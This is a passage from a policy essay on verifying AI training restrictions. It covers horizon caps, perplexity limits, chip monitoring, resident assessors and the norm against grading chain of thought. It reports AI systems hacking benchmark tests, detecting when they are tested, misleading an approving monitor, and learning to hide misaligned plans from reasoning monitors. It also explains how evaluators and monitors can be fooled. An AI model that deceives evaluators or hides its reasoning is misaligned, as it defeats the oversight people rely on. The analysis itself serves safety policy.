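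Rivals can use some of this work almost for free once it is published. Zhong and colleagues released their software, their repaired tests and 3,632 records of successful hacks. Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks. OpenAI's published audit helped every developer that had been relying on SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from the software's history.

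Publishing the hacks themselves carries some risk, because a developer could accidentally include them in its training data. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model on examples of reward hacking led to other kinds of misbehaviour.

People do not always act on what others publish. The participant who audited SWE-Bench Pro reported the faults to its maintainers and got no reply. According to Rajan, the maintainers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks for a later version, which took engineers 404 hours, or about 50 minutes a task. That was a manageable amount of work, but it left many of the tests open to attack. Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version and found 23 of them hackable.

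All of these examples concern public benchmarks or open training sets. A frontier developer's own training environments are trade secrets, and the developer can improve them without telling anyone what was wrong. It may share a general method, such as testing in a separate environment, while keeping the thousands of repaired tasks to itself. Rivals would then have to repeat most of the work, and a rival that saw no commercial benefit might not bother. Outside assessors could at least find out which developers had done the work.

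### Models that understand their evaluators

Better evaluators may fail when a model understands how they work. Gao and colleagues warned that their formula might not hold for such a model, because the models they tested were not capable enough to manipulate the evaluator deliberately. Their falling curve describes a model that drifts into answers the evaluator misjudges. A model that knew which answers the evaluator would misjudge could go straight to them, perhaps while changing very little else about its behaviour.

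Current models already show simple forms of this. In Rajan's audit, one software change checked whether it was running in a test and behaved differently if so. Chen and colleagues found that 39 of the 1,601 methods their AI researchers submitted, or 2.4%, involved cheating. Most of the AI researchers that cheated merely resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Eight tried to mislead the AI that approved their proposals. One planned to include a forbidden kind of training example and reasoned, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern".

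None of the deceptive attempts ranked among the top three methods for the failure it addressed, which suggests that the safeguards worked. But the 2.4% figure includes only the attempts that the monitor caught. The monitor used the same model as the AI researchers, so it may have had the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say that their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

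Zhong and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to give the defender more information than the attacker. Their hacker could read the tests' source code during hardening, but the stronger AI that later attacked the repaired tests could not. This let Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, build KernelBench tests that resisted both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Rajan, a similar method from *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

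This answer works best if the model has little information about its evaluator, but long training gives it many chances to learn. If the shop agent loses reward whenever a stock count goes badly, it can learn when the counts happen and what the auditors overlook without reading their instructions. Replacing the evaluator from time to time would help, as in the calculation by Gao and colleagues. A shorter horizon would also help, because it removes the reward for preparing a deception months ahead.

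### Safer training may invite more of it

A developer that trusts its evaluator more may also take more risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study this kind of response, called risk compensation, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. At each point, a state can wait, deploy a more powerful version, or deploy a safer one. The more powerful version improves the state's chances of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would also hurt its rival.

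Making the powerful version safer lowers the danger from a state that would have deployed it anyway, but it can also tempt a more cautious state to switch to it. Stafford and colleagues find that the added danger from this switch sometimes outweighs the benefit, so that an advance in safety raises the total risk. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always reduce the risk. Bitter enemies reach this point at a lower level of safety, because they are willing to deploy the powerful version while it is still quite dangerous. Milder rivals hold back until it is safer, so improvements can tempt them over a wider range of safety levels.

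AI companies are probably milder rivals than hostile states, so on this reasoning they may be more prone to risk compensation. The model does not show how large the effect would be. In Gan's model of AI developers, which uses invented values, going faster cancelled at most about a third of the benefit of better safety research. That would make hardening less useful but still worthwhile. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits the general pattern, since it improved its monitoring and resumed most of the riskier training it had paused. Outsiders cannot tell whether that training was safer overall than more cautious training under the old monitoring would have been.

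Under the formula from Gao and colleagues, a developer could waste a better evaluator by training too far. In the worked case, the larger reward model makes it worthwhile to train to a distance of 10.3 instead of 4.5. A developer that overconfidently trained to about 21 would bring the true reward back down to 1.79, no better than it could have achieved with the smaller reward model. The trained model would also have moved much further from the original, into behaviour the developer understood less well.

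The developer could guard against this by using the larger reward model and still stopping at 4.5. It would keep just over half of the possible improvement without increasing the distance. But a limit on how far training may change a model is itself a training restriction, and a developer that followed it would give up the difference between 2.46 and 3.09, while its rivals would not have to.

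## Which training rules outsiders could check

A developer that caps its own training horizon can check its compliance by reading its own code, but its rivals can't read that code. A developer that suspects others of cheating has less reason to follow the rule. This problem is a large part of the argument's fourth premise, that agreement on restraint is hard to reach and keep.

To check a training rule, outsiders need a definition that engineers can't easily get around and evidence of compliance that outsiders can examine. The rule also has to reduce the danger that a model rewarded for the results of long tasks will learn to deceive its evaluator.

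| Rule | Definition | What outsiders would have to check | Protection against learned deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | Vague, because other methods also favour high scores | Every use of a model as well as its training | Partial, because the other methods remain |
| Process-based rewards only | Clear until the reviewer learns from results | The reward code and the reviewer's own training | Good against multi-step hacks, weak against fooling the reviewer |
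| A cap on horizon | Clear in steps, but a step can be any size | The code that assigns credit | Good against multi-step hacks if the steps are small |
| A cap on training compute | Clear, as a number of operations | The chips and what they ran | Indirect, through less capable models |
| A limit on perplexity | Clear for one test text and one way of dividing it into tokens | The model as it stood after pre-training | Indirect, and none against changes in post-training |

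Caps on compute and perplexity are the easiest to check, but they don't restrict what a developer rewards. The other three rules concern rewards, and compliance with them depends on details inside the developer's systems.

### Christiano's case for limiting size

In the exchange about approval-based training, Paul Christiano's opponent wanted to outlaw advanced reinforcement learning but let developers train models to imitate people. Christiano replied that a "no RL" rule would not work, because developers have other ways of finding behaviour that scores well.

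One way around the ban is to have a shop agent write a thousand business plans, have a second model score them, and carry out the one with the highest score. This involves no training, but the search favours plans that exploit the second model's mistakes. A developer could also train a model to predict which actions lead to a high reward, then have it take those actions. Or it could use expert iteration, in which a model learns to imitate its own best attempts. To stop all of this, assessors would have to monitor every use of AI closely, not just training runs. Christiano also doubted that the ban would do much about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training for the sake of some other goal.

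He thought a rule of "no big models" would be much easier to enforce. He also thought it came closer to the source of the danger, which he saw as the amount of optimisation that developers do without understanding what it produces. He would rather see small models trained on an overseer's judgements than large ones trained by imitation.

His opponent disagreed with that ranking and thought that giving a model the new objective of winning approval was more likely to cause problems than making an imitator bigger, though problems were unlikely either way. The opponent was also stricter about what counts as a consequence. If an overseer discusses a proposal with a large group of people and AI assistants before marking it, the proposal has already affected the group, and an agent can earn reward by swaying them. A process-based rule would therefore have to limit how much a reviewer may consult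 others. The opponent also suggested that a state with a vast workforce of imitation-trained AIs could prevent anyone from developing illegal reinforcement learning, which may be true but doesn't help a state that has no such workforce yet.

A ban on "reinforcement learning" would be hard to draft because it is unclear what the term covers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard textbook that it might be considered to cover all of AI. In an online discussion, researchers couldn't agree whether it includes a program like MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. One argued that the label matters less than how much freedom the algorithm has to find strategies its designers didn't intend. This describes the danger better, but assessors have no way to measure that freedom.

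### What a cap on compute would miss

A cap on training compute limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model. The number is easy to define, but how capable a model can be made with that many operations changes every year.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's published model designs with each year's public training data, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training was about 44 times as efficient in 2025 as in 2019. A regulator would then have had to cut a cap on training compute by almost half every year to hold capability steady. The largest of these models used 10¹⁹ operations, far fewer than a frontier model, so the rate at the frontier could be different.

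Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues showed that small models can be dishonest too. A size limit restricts how much harm such a model can do and perhaps how cleverly it can deceive, but a developer could respond by using more of its allowance to train on long tasks.

### Pachocki's limits on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text, and published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. The quantity he tracks, log-perplexity, is

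L = −(1/n) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where n is the number of tokens in a test text that the model has not trained on, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A perfect predictor would have an L of zero.

OpenAI's test text comes from its internal codebase. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37% and GPT-4 gave it 40%. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki reported that a model that scored about 0.76, a probability of 47%, began to answer open questions in mathematics. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, a probability of about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

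OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of a milestone, a successor to monitors that read a model's chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that he had written in September that OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring was "progressively diminishing". But he named no first limit or starting date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. IBTimes' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the proposal also leaves open how anyone would measure the milestone and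 who would verify it.

The measure has an advantage over compute because a developer's perplexity falls when it finds better data or a better design, even though its compute does not. This holds whether people or AIs had the idea, which matters to Pachocki because he thinks AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* collects several favourable replies. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to base limits on, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test text.

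Microsoft could make that comparison because OpenAI let it use the text and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Other developers divide it differently, which changes the score. Suppose one model's tokens average four characters and another's average three. If the first has a loss of 0.8 per token and the second 0.6, the second looks a quarter better, but both have a loss of 0.2 per character and predict the text equally well. Suleyman suggested reporting the loss per byte of text instead, which would solve this problem.

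Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model trained on more code will do better on a test made of code, whatever its other abilities. For this reason, Patel and Han compared their models using multiple-choice questions and similar tests rather than loss on a fixed text.

A binding limit would also give developers near it a reason to score badly, whereas companies now want their scores to look good. A developer could hold some code back from pre-training and teach it to the model afterwards, or submit an earlier version of the model. Assessors would therefore need a secret test text, a copy of the base model (the model as it stands after pre-training), and some proof that the developer went on to use that model. The test would take little compute, since the model only has to be run over the text once.

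The most important weakness here is that perplexity leaves out post-training. Zvi points out that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while its models improved enormously. Most of the improvement came from post-training and from teaching models to reason. Pachocki, who took part in that work, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. In April 2026, he also discussed extending reinforcement learning to longer tasks, according to the summary of Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). A perplexity limit would not have restricted any of this work. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself concedes that reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

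O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, argues that perplexity can't be used to predict what an agent will do with access to a real system, and prefers testing behaviour in isolated environments. Such tests measure dangerous behaviour more directly, but a capable model can more easily recognise them as tests. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, largely avoids this problem.

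It is also hard to predict how soon a given limit would restrict developers. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the rate changed because OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the new rate may not last, and a limit that negotiators based on it could restrict nobody for years.

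### Hard cases for rules on rewards

Rules on rewards are less precise than they look. Suppose a developer has promised not to train its shop agent on annual profit but still wants the agent to make a profit.

It could let the agent run the simulated shop a thousand times, keep the ten most profitable years, and train the agent to imitate them. This is Christiano's expert iteration, and the training step is ordinary text prediction. The simplest reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts a model, for each attempt, in proportion to

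R · ∇log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the attempt, ∇log p is the adjustment that would make the attempt more likely, and R is the reward. If R is 1 for the ten best years and 0 for the rest, reinforcement learning and imitation start by pushing the model in the same direction. A ban on reinforcement learning by name would allow one and forbid the other. A ban on all selection by results would catch both, but it might also catch pre-training, because people keep and publish programs that work.

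A cap on horizon handles this case better, as long as choosing which attempts to keep counts as part of the "reward". December's profit then affects what the agent learns from its January decisions, so the horizon is a year.

The developer could instead train on single days. Each day begins where the last one ended, but the agent's actions are rewarded only for that day's profit. This complies with a one-day cap, and the agent gains nothing in training by preparing in March for a fraud in November. The developer can then let the trained agent run the shop for a year. Whether that is safe depends on whether deception learned on short tasks carries over to long ones, which Shah and Carlsmith disagree about.

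A developer could use the same arrangement to get around the cap by training fifty agents day by day and keeping the one with the best accounts in December. No single adjustment would break the rule, but choosing among the fifty selects for results over a whole year. A rule could hardly forbid developers from comparing versions of a model before release, since they do so routinely, but it could limit how many versions they compare in this way.

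A third case is a reviewer that marks each step promptly but has learned from outcomes. Suppose the reviewer is a model trained on records of thousands of simulated years, and it predicts December's profit from a proposal made in March. It never sees what the proposal leads to, so it seems to satisfy the ban on marking by direct observation. But suppose the developer retrains it after every round, and in the first round some agents take over the bookkeeping and inflate their profits. The reviewer learns that taking over the bookkeeping goes with high profits and gives that proposal a high mark in the second round, so the agent is still rewarded for fraud, one round later.

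Banning reviewers who have learned from outcomes would be too strict, because it would exclude any experienced shopkeeper. A workable rule might require the developer to finalize the reviewer before the agent's training begins and to keep results from the agent and its predecessors out of the reviewer's training. Assessors would then have to inspect the histories of both the agent and the reviewer.

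Finally, the developer could copy an agent that somebody else trained on yearly profit, by collecting that agent's decisions and training its own model to predict them. The developer's training has no reward and no horizon, but its model may acquire the habits that the long-horizon training produced. None of the rules on rewards covers copying unless it also restricts where training data comes from. Copying also weakens a cap on compute, because the developer can skip much of the compute-intensive trial and error.

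### Monitoring chips

Whatever the rule, most proposals for verification begin with hardware, because advanced AI chips are expensive and few companies can make them. Yonadav Shavit set out an early and influential scheme in 2023 for verifying rules on large training runs. It works roughly like this:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can gather a large stock in secret.
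2. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
3. The developer keeps a record of every large training run, including the data and settings.
4. An inspector picks some snapshots and asks the developer to show which run produced them. By repeating parts of the run, the inspector can test whether the record is true.

Shavit designed the scheme to keep the developer's models and data confidential. An inspector checking a cap on compute mainly needs to know how large the run was, but checking a cap on horizon also requires the rewards and the rule for assigning credit. Repeating part of a reinforcement-learning run is also awkward, because the agent chooses its actions partly at random and its environment may have changed. The inspector might have to trust the recorded attempts and repeat only the adjustments made to the model afterwards.

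*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check compliance with a ban on research into more capable AI. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted a treaty containing such a ban. The paper covers more than training restrictions and doesn't say which research should be illegal, but many of its mechanisms would also work for checking rules on training.

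One way to check a training rule is to classify what chips are doing from outside signs such as power draw and memory use. Cloud companies already offer such tools to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. If a rule forbade all new training, the classifier would only have to distinguish training from inference, which is running a finished model. Scher warns that most realistic rules would be harder to enforce this way.

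### Why reinforcement learning looks like ordinary service

In each round of reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, an evaluator scores them, and the model is adjusted. Only the adjustment is training in the narrow sense. The attempts are inference, and so is the scoring if the evaluator is an AI.

An attempt at a hard task may take hours because the model writes one token at a time. The training step that then adjusts the model can process the finished text much faster because all the tokens already exist. Most of the chips may therefore spend most of their time doing the same work they would do for a paying customer using an agent.

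A developer can also produce the attempts in the data centre that serves its customers and make the adjustments in a separate, smaller one. It might not need to stage the attempts at all. When a customer's agent finishes a job, the developer could save the record, note whether the customer kept the work or complained, and train on it a month later. The original session would be ordinary service, so an inspector watching it would see no sign of training.

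Changes in a model's weights could help inspectors tell reinforcement learning from ordinary use. A model in service usually keeps the same weights for weeks, while a model in reinforcement learning changes after every round, and the machines generating its attempts need the new weights. If each machine reported a fingerprint of the weights it was running, an inspector could ask about unexplained changes. Scher discusses a stricter version, in which chips run only approved models. The chips would have to prove which model they were running, which is difficult with today's proprietary hardware and software. The closest precedent, technology meant to stop people copying films and music, has a poor record.

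A perfect method for telling training apart from serving users would be enough to enforce a ban on training, but not a cap on horizon. Such a cap permits reinforcement learning but limits how far back training can credit earlier actions for a reward. The chips would draw about the same power whether the horizon was one step or a year, so an inspector has to look at the code.

### Reading the reward code

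An assessor with access to the training code could look up the discount factor γ, which sets the horizon, and check whether the program adds later rewards to earlier steps. Compliance could depend on a single number in one file, so the assessor could check it quickly, but the developer could change it just as quickly after the assessor left.

Scher describes a cryptographically signed ledger of an organisation's code, which would let inspectors audit the code later and make it hard for the organisation to change past entries. He also proposes that AI systems screen all code at high-risk organisations and report only what is relevant to compliance, so that inspectors don't learn trade secrets. Inspectors would need to be sure that the screening happened every time, that nobody had tricked the screening AI, and that the AI was not working against the inspectors.

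Training on large monitored clusters could get an extra review. Scher wants developers to submit all the code for such training so that inspectors can look for new methods that came from illegal research. The same review could cover rewards, but it would have to check more than the line that contains γ, because a developer can put a long horizon somewhere else. For example, a shop simulator could end each episode after one day but reward the agent with an estimate of the year's profit. If the estimate comes from a model retrained on the agent's past results, this is the third hard case again. An assessor would have to read the simulator's code and find out where the estimate came from.

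A frontier developer has many training environments, but Rajan's audit suggests that AI can read them cheaply. That audit looked for tests that accept bad work. Such tests are easier to identify than the origin of a reward, so checking a rule on horizons could cost more.

Data is harder to inspect than code. Scher cites methods by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud for proving that a developer trained a model on particular data, but says the methods need more research before inspectors can use them. An agreement could limit AI-generated training data or specify which models may produce it, and either rule would help limit copying. Inspectors would have to identify AI-generated text reliably to enforce either rule.

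A recent case at OpenAI shows how much an outside check can miss even when a company cooperates. OpenAI found that it had accidentally let some of its graders see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, despite a norm against training on it. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts in training GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI argued that the model's reasoning was still as easy to monitor as before. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's account and described how this could be wrong. If the model revealed misaligned goals in a tiny share of those attempts, and the grader marked it down only then, the model could have learned to hide those goals while its overall monitoring score stayed the same. OpenAI's staff thought this unlikely but "could not share justification".

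The reviewer had the company's goodwill and a published report, but not the records needed to settle the question. The case also shows that a developer can break a rule on rewards by accident. Until someone noticed the mistake, an assessor who only asked the company whether it was complying would have received an honest but wrong answer.

### Asking the people who would know

Engineers who run the training can easily see a change in horizon that outsiders cannot, so staff are an unusually valuable source of evidence. Scher ranks whistleblowers among the most useful mechanisms, and they need no new technology. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An international scheme could also promise asylum to informants and their families.

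Whistleblowing depends on someone choosing to speak, but inspectors can also interview staff at a facility. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to do this, and Scher suggests the same for AI researchers. Polygraphs might help to decide whom to investigate further, but scientists have not established that polygraphs work as a screening tool.

Another cheap measure is to have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that the company is doing no forbidden work. A very capable cheat could get around this, but the statements would have more effect on a law-abiding company, because several people would have to find out what the company is doing and take responsibility for it. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying.

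The most demanding option is to station outside assessors at the company full-time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. To check a horizon cap, a resident assessor could watch for changes to the reward code between formal reviews and ask the engineers about them informally.

These methods will change as AI does more of the research. Fewer people will know what a training run rewards, so fewer will be able to report it. Scher notes that AI systems doing research are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. But monitoring them intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. A developer could save every instruction about rewards that these systems receive, so that an assessor could read them.

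### Known companies and secret projects

Most of these checks depend on the inspector knowing where the developer is. Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem. According to a 2025 study by Barnett that he cites, developers could have worked out about half the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight top-end chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

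Small clusters are less of a problem for a training restriction than for a ban on research. Testing an idea may take only eight chips, but applying long-horizon training to a frontier model takes far more, along with the model's weights. Many ideas that work in small experiments also fail at scale, so a secret laboratory would eventually want a large cluster, which inspectors are much more likely to know about. A training restriction would be harder to check if someone could steal a frontier model's weights, because they could start with post-training and skip pretraining, the most expensive stage.

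Scher also considers testing finished models for gains in capability that permitted methods can't explain. This would be a useful way to flag possible violations where inspectors have little access to training. It could not prove a violation, because researchers can't accurately predict what a given amount of compute and data will produce, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The test would be even weaker for a horizon cap, since an excellent shop agent might come from a permitted method, and an agent trained with a forbidden method might conceal how good it is.

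Scher's catalogue includes several mechanisms that governments could introduce fairly easily: whistleblower schemes, interviews, signed statements and traditional intelligence gathering. Checking what chips are doing needs substantial research first. Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify a ban on research overall.

A cap on horizon has better prospects among a handful of known companies that agree to let assessors read their reward code. Most of the engineering is simple, and the hard cases need careful drafting more than new science. But the companies would have to open their most closely guarded systems to outsiders, whereas a cap on compute might require little more than counting chips and hours. Assessors would still be unable to check secret projects, and Scher expects these to become harder to stop once AI can do most AI research, because a secret laboratory would then still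 need chips but not experts who might reveal it.

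## Voluntary norms and industry standards

A training restriction could hold without a law if developers had their own reasons to follow it. The norm against rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought already has considerable support among safety researchers. Developers give up little by following this norm, at least for now, which would probably not be true of a cap on training horizon.

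### Leaving the chain of thought alone

The norm exists because a model may respond to a penalty on bad thoughts by hiding them, which could mislead the developer. Suppose a shop agent falsifies its accounts in 100 of every 10,000 attempts and mentions the plan in its reasoning in 90 of those. A monitor that reads the reasoning catches those 90 and misses 10. The developer then penalises every attempt in which the monitor finds such a plan. After more training, the agent falsifies the accounts in only 40 of every 10,000 attempts, but mentions the plan in just 4 of those. The monitor now detects about 96% less fraud, but fraud has fallen by only 60%, and the number of frauds the monitor misses has risen from 10 to 36.

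"Chain of Thought Monitorability", a joint position paper published in July 2025 by researchers from several organisations, argues that when an AI system reasons in human language, people can search its reasoning for an intention to misbehave. It acknowledges that this method, like every known method of oversight, misses some misbehaviour, and recommends using it alongside others. It asks developers only to consider how their decisions would affect the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. One co-author described preserving that ability as a medium-term measure that might not work for superintelligent systems but would give researchers more time to study capable models whose reasoning they could still read. Another researcher welcomed the paper but pointed out that it didn't commit anyone to anything.

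OpenAI has since written a firmer rule. Its September 2026 guidelines recommend that automated graders not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Anthropic's closest change in 2026 was to assess new algorithms for ease of monitoring, which does not restrict what graders may see. DeepSeek had largely followed the norm before the position paper existed, when it trained R1-Zero without scoring the reasoning.

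Developers face no penalty for breaking the norm. After OpenAI accidentally let graders see some of GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning, outsiders could question the company's account only because it had chosen to publish one.

### Why process-based training found less support

A safety researcher who remembered the earlier debate about process-based training thought it had never produced as much consensus as the chain-of-thought norm. One likely reason is that process-based training needs an overseer to judge every step, which takes more work than rewarding only results and leaving the reasoning unscored.

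The act that the norm rules out is also fairly clear. A developer can follow the norm by controlling what text reaches the grader, and its engineers can check this by reading the code. DeepSeek's team, by contrast, had trouble defining a step in general reasoning.

A developer that keeps the norm gets most of the benefit itself, because it can still use its models' reasoning to catch them misbehaving, even if a rival breaks the norm. In terms of the earlier inequality, cooperating can leave it better off than defecting whatever the rival does, so it needs neither trust nor an agreement. A cap on horizon also protects the developer that adopts it, but would make its models less capable without limiting its rivals' models.

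These advantages are limited, and it is sometimes unclear whether a developer is training on a model's reasoning. Suppose the grader never sees the reasoning, but the developer discards every attempt in which a monitor found a plan to commit fraud, then trains on the rest. The model still learns only from attempts whose reasoning looked innocent, much as if the grader had given the others no reward. A developer could also train several versions of a model and release the one whose reasoning is flagged least often.

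The private benefit may not outweigh the temptation either. The researcher who pointed out that the 2025 paper bound no one also expected companies to discover that penalising bad thoughts during training reduced bad behaviour after release. In the invented example, it reduces bad behaviour by 60%. A company under pressure from customers and the press might take that improvement and accept the hidden drawback. Another participant in the discussion replied that companies could show users a tidy summary of the reasoning without training the reasoning itself to look tidy. This would satisfy a company that cared only about appearances, but it would not reduce fraud.

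The norm against grading a model's reasoning in training also conflicts with evaluator hardening. A grader that read the reasoning would probably catch more reward hacking at first than one that saw only the finished work. A developer that keeps the norm gives up this easy way to harden its evaluator because grading the reasoning could make it untrustworthy and ruin one of the developer's best ways to monitor the model.

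Even perfect compliance with a norm against training on models' written reasoning would not ensure that the reasoning stays informative. OpenAI had such a norm, yet Pachocki warned in September 2026 that the company could rely on the reasoning less and less. Models might come to do more of their thinking without writing it down. In 2025, some researchers already feared that companies would switch to systems that reason in internal numbers instead of words. Forbidding that switch would take a broader norm against any method that makes models harder to monitor. Such a norm would be vaguer, and following it would mean giving up performance if unreadable reasoning turned out to work better.

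### The pledges of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies announced or planned four arrangements that could support a voluntary training rule. None is known to limit horizons or outcome-based rewards.

| Arrangement | Effect on training methods | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors at Anthropic | They can check the training practices that the company claims to follow | METR and other organisations that Anthropic engages | The assessors can publish what they found |
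| OpenAI's safety cases | Conditions on reinforcement-learning runs | OpenAI, with oversight from a board committee | The model should not advance to the next stage |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | None reported, since its standards would cover testing before release | Auditors that the authority certifies | Undecided |
| White House accord | Monitoring during training, with no limit on methods | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company should fix the problem, with no legal penalty |

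### Assessors with desks in the building

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: outside assessors, coordination between companies, and coordination between countries. He doesn't insist on this order, but he considers the assessors essential for verifying any promise about pace. They would have continuing access like an employee's, and would check whether the company kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training pipelines as well as finished models. He cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

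Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so using them to study the risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes current models show enough of the real problems for an extra year or two of research to greatly reduce the danger. This argument for delay would support restricting long-horizon training only if researchers could use the time to learn how to do such training safely.

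Three leaders of rival companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, endorsed the essay on the day it appeared, though Hassabis added that "the details need working through" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The companies had not settled what would count as slow or what the assessors would do. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official who opposed a slowdown, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they had wanted regulation to protect their own position. His challenge made doing nothing more damaging to their reputations.

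A month later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team of assessors from METR was receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organisations. It said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because information about computing power and training is commercially sensitive. Someone checking a training restriction would need that information, so resident assessors could make important checks that published material does not allow. Anthropic wants assessors to have expertise in frontier models and to own no equity in the company they assess.

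CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, confirms that Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic may redact some material, including customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. CNA gives these only as examples, so Anthropic might also be able to redact how it assigns credit for rewards, which would matter a great deal for a horizon cap.

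METR's team of six may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs calls the arrangement a pilot. He says large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, while METR's team will struggle just to read the documents Anthropic produces. John Strand, who owns another security company, calls the access "the best news I've seen all week" and hopes every frontier developer will follow.

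A small team of assessors can find common faults by sampling, but would need automated searches for rare ones. Suppose a faulty program shows the model's reasoning to a grader in 1.5% of attempts, as happened at OpenAI. An assessor who examined 200 randomly chosen attempts, with records of what the grader saw, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one affected attempt. If the fault affected one attempt in 10,000, the chance would be only 2%. A small team could check a cap on horizon fairly easily if the developer used the same credit-assignment code for all its training, because the assessors could read that code once and then watch for changes. They would need much longer to look for long horizons hidden in the reward models or simulators of individual environments.

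The assessors mostly check a company against its own statements, which is their main limitation. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes Amodei as writing that they can establish whether a company is following the training practices it claims to follow. If Anthropic announced a cap on horizon, METR could report a breach. Anthropic has announced no such cap, so METR could describe the risks of long-horizon training but could not accuse the company of breaking a promise. The right to publish also does not let METR stop a training run. Amodei argues that companies should set standards together while legislation is pending, and that permanent assessors would help because each company could trust that the others were complying. In his November essay, he also asked for a law requiring companies to give assessors this access.

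### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's proposal deals more directly with training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because the complexity that comes with new levels of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

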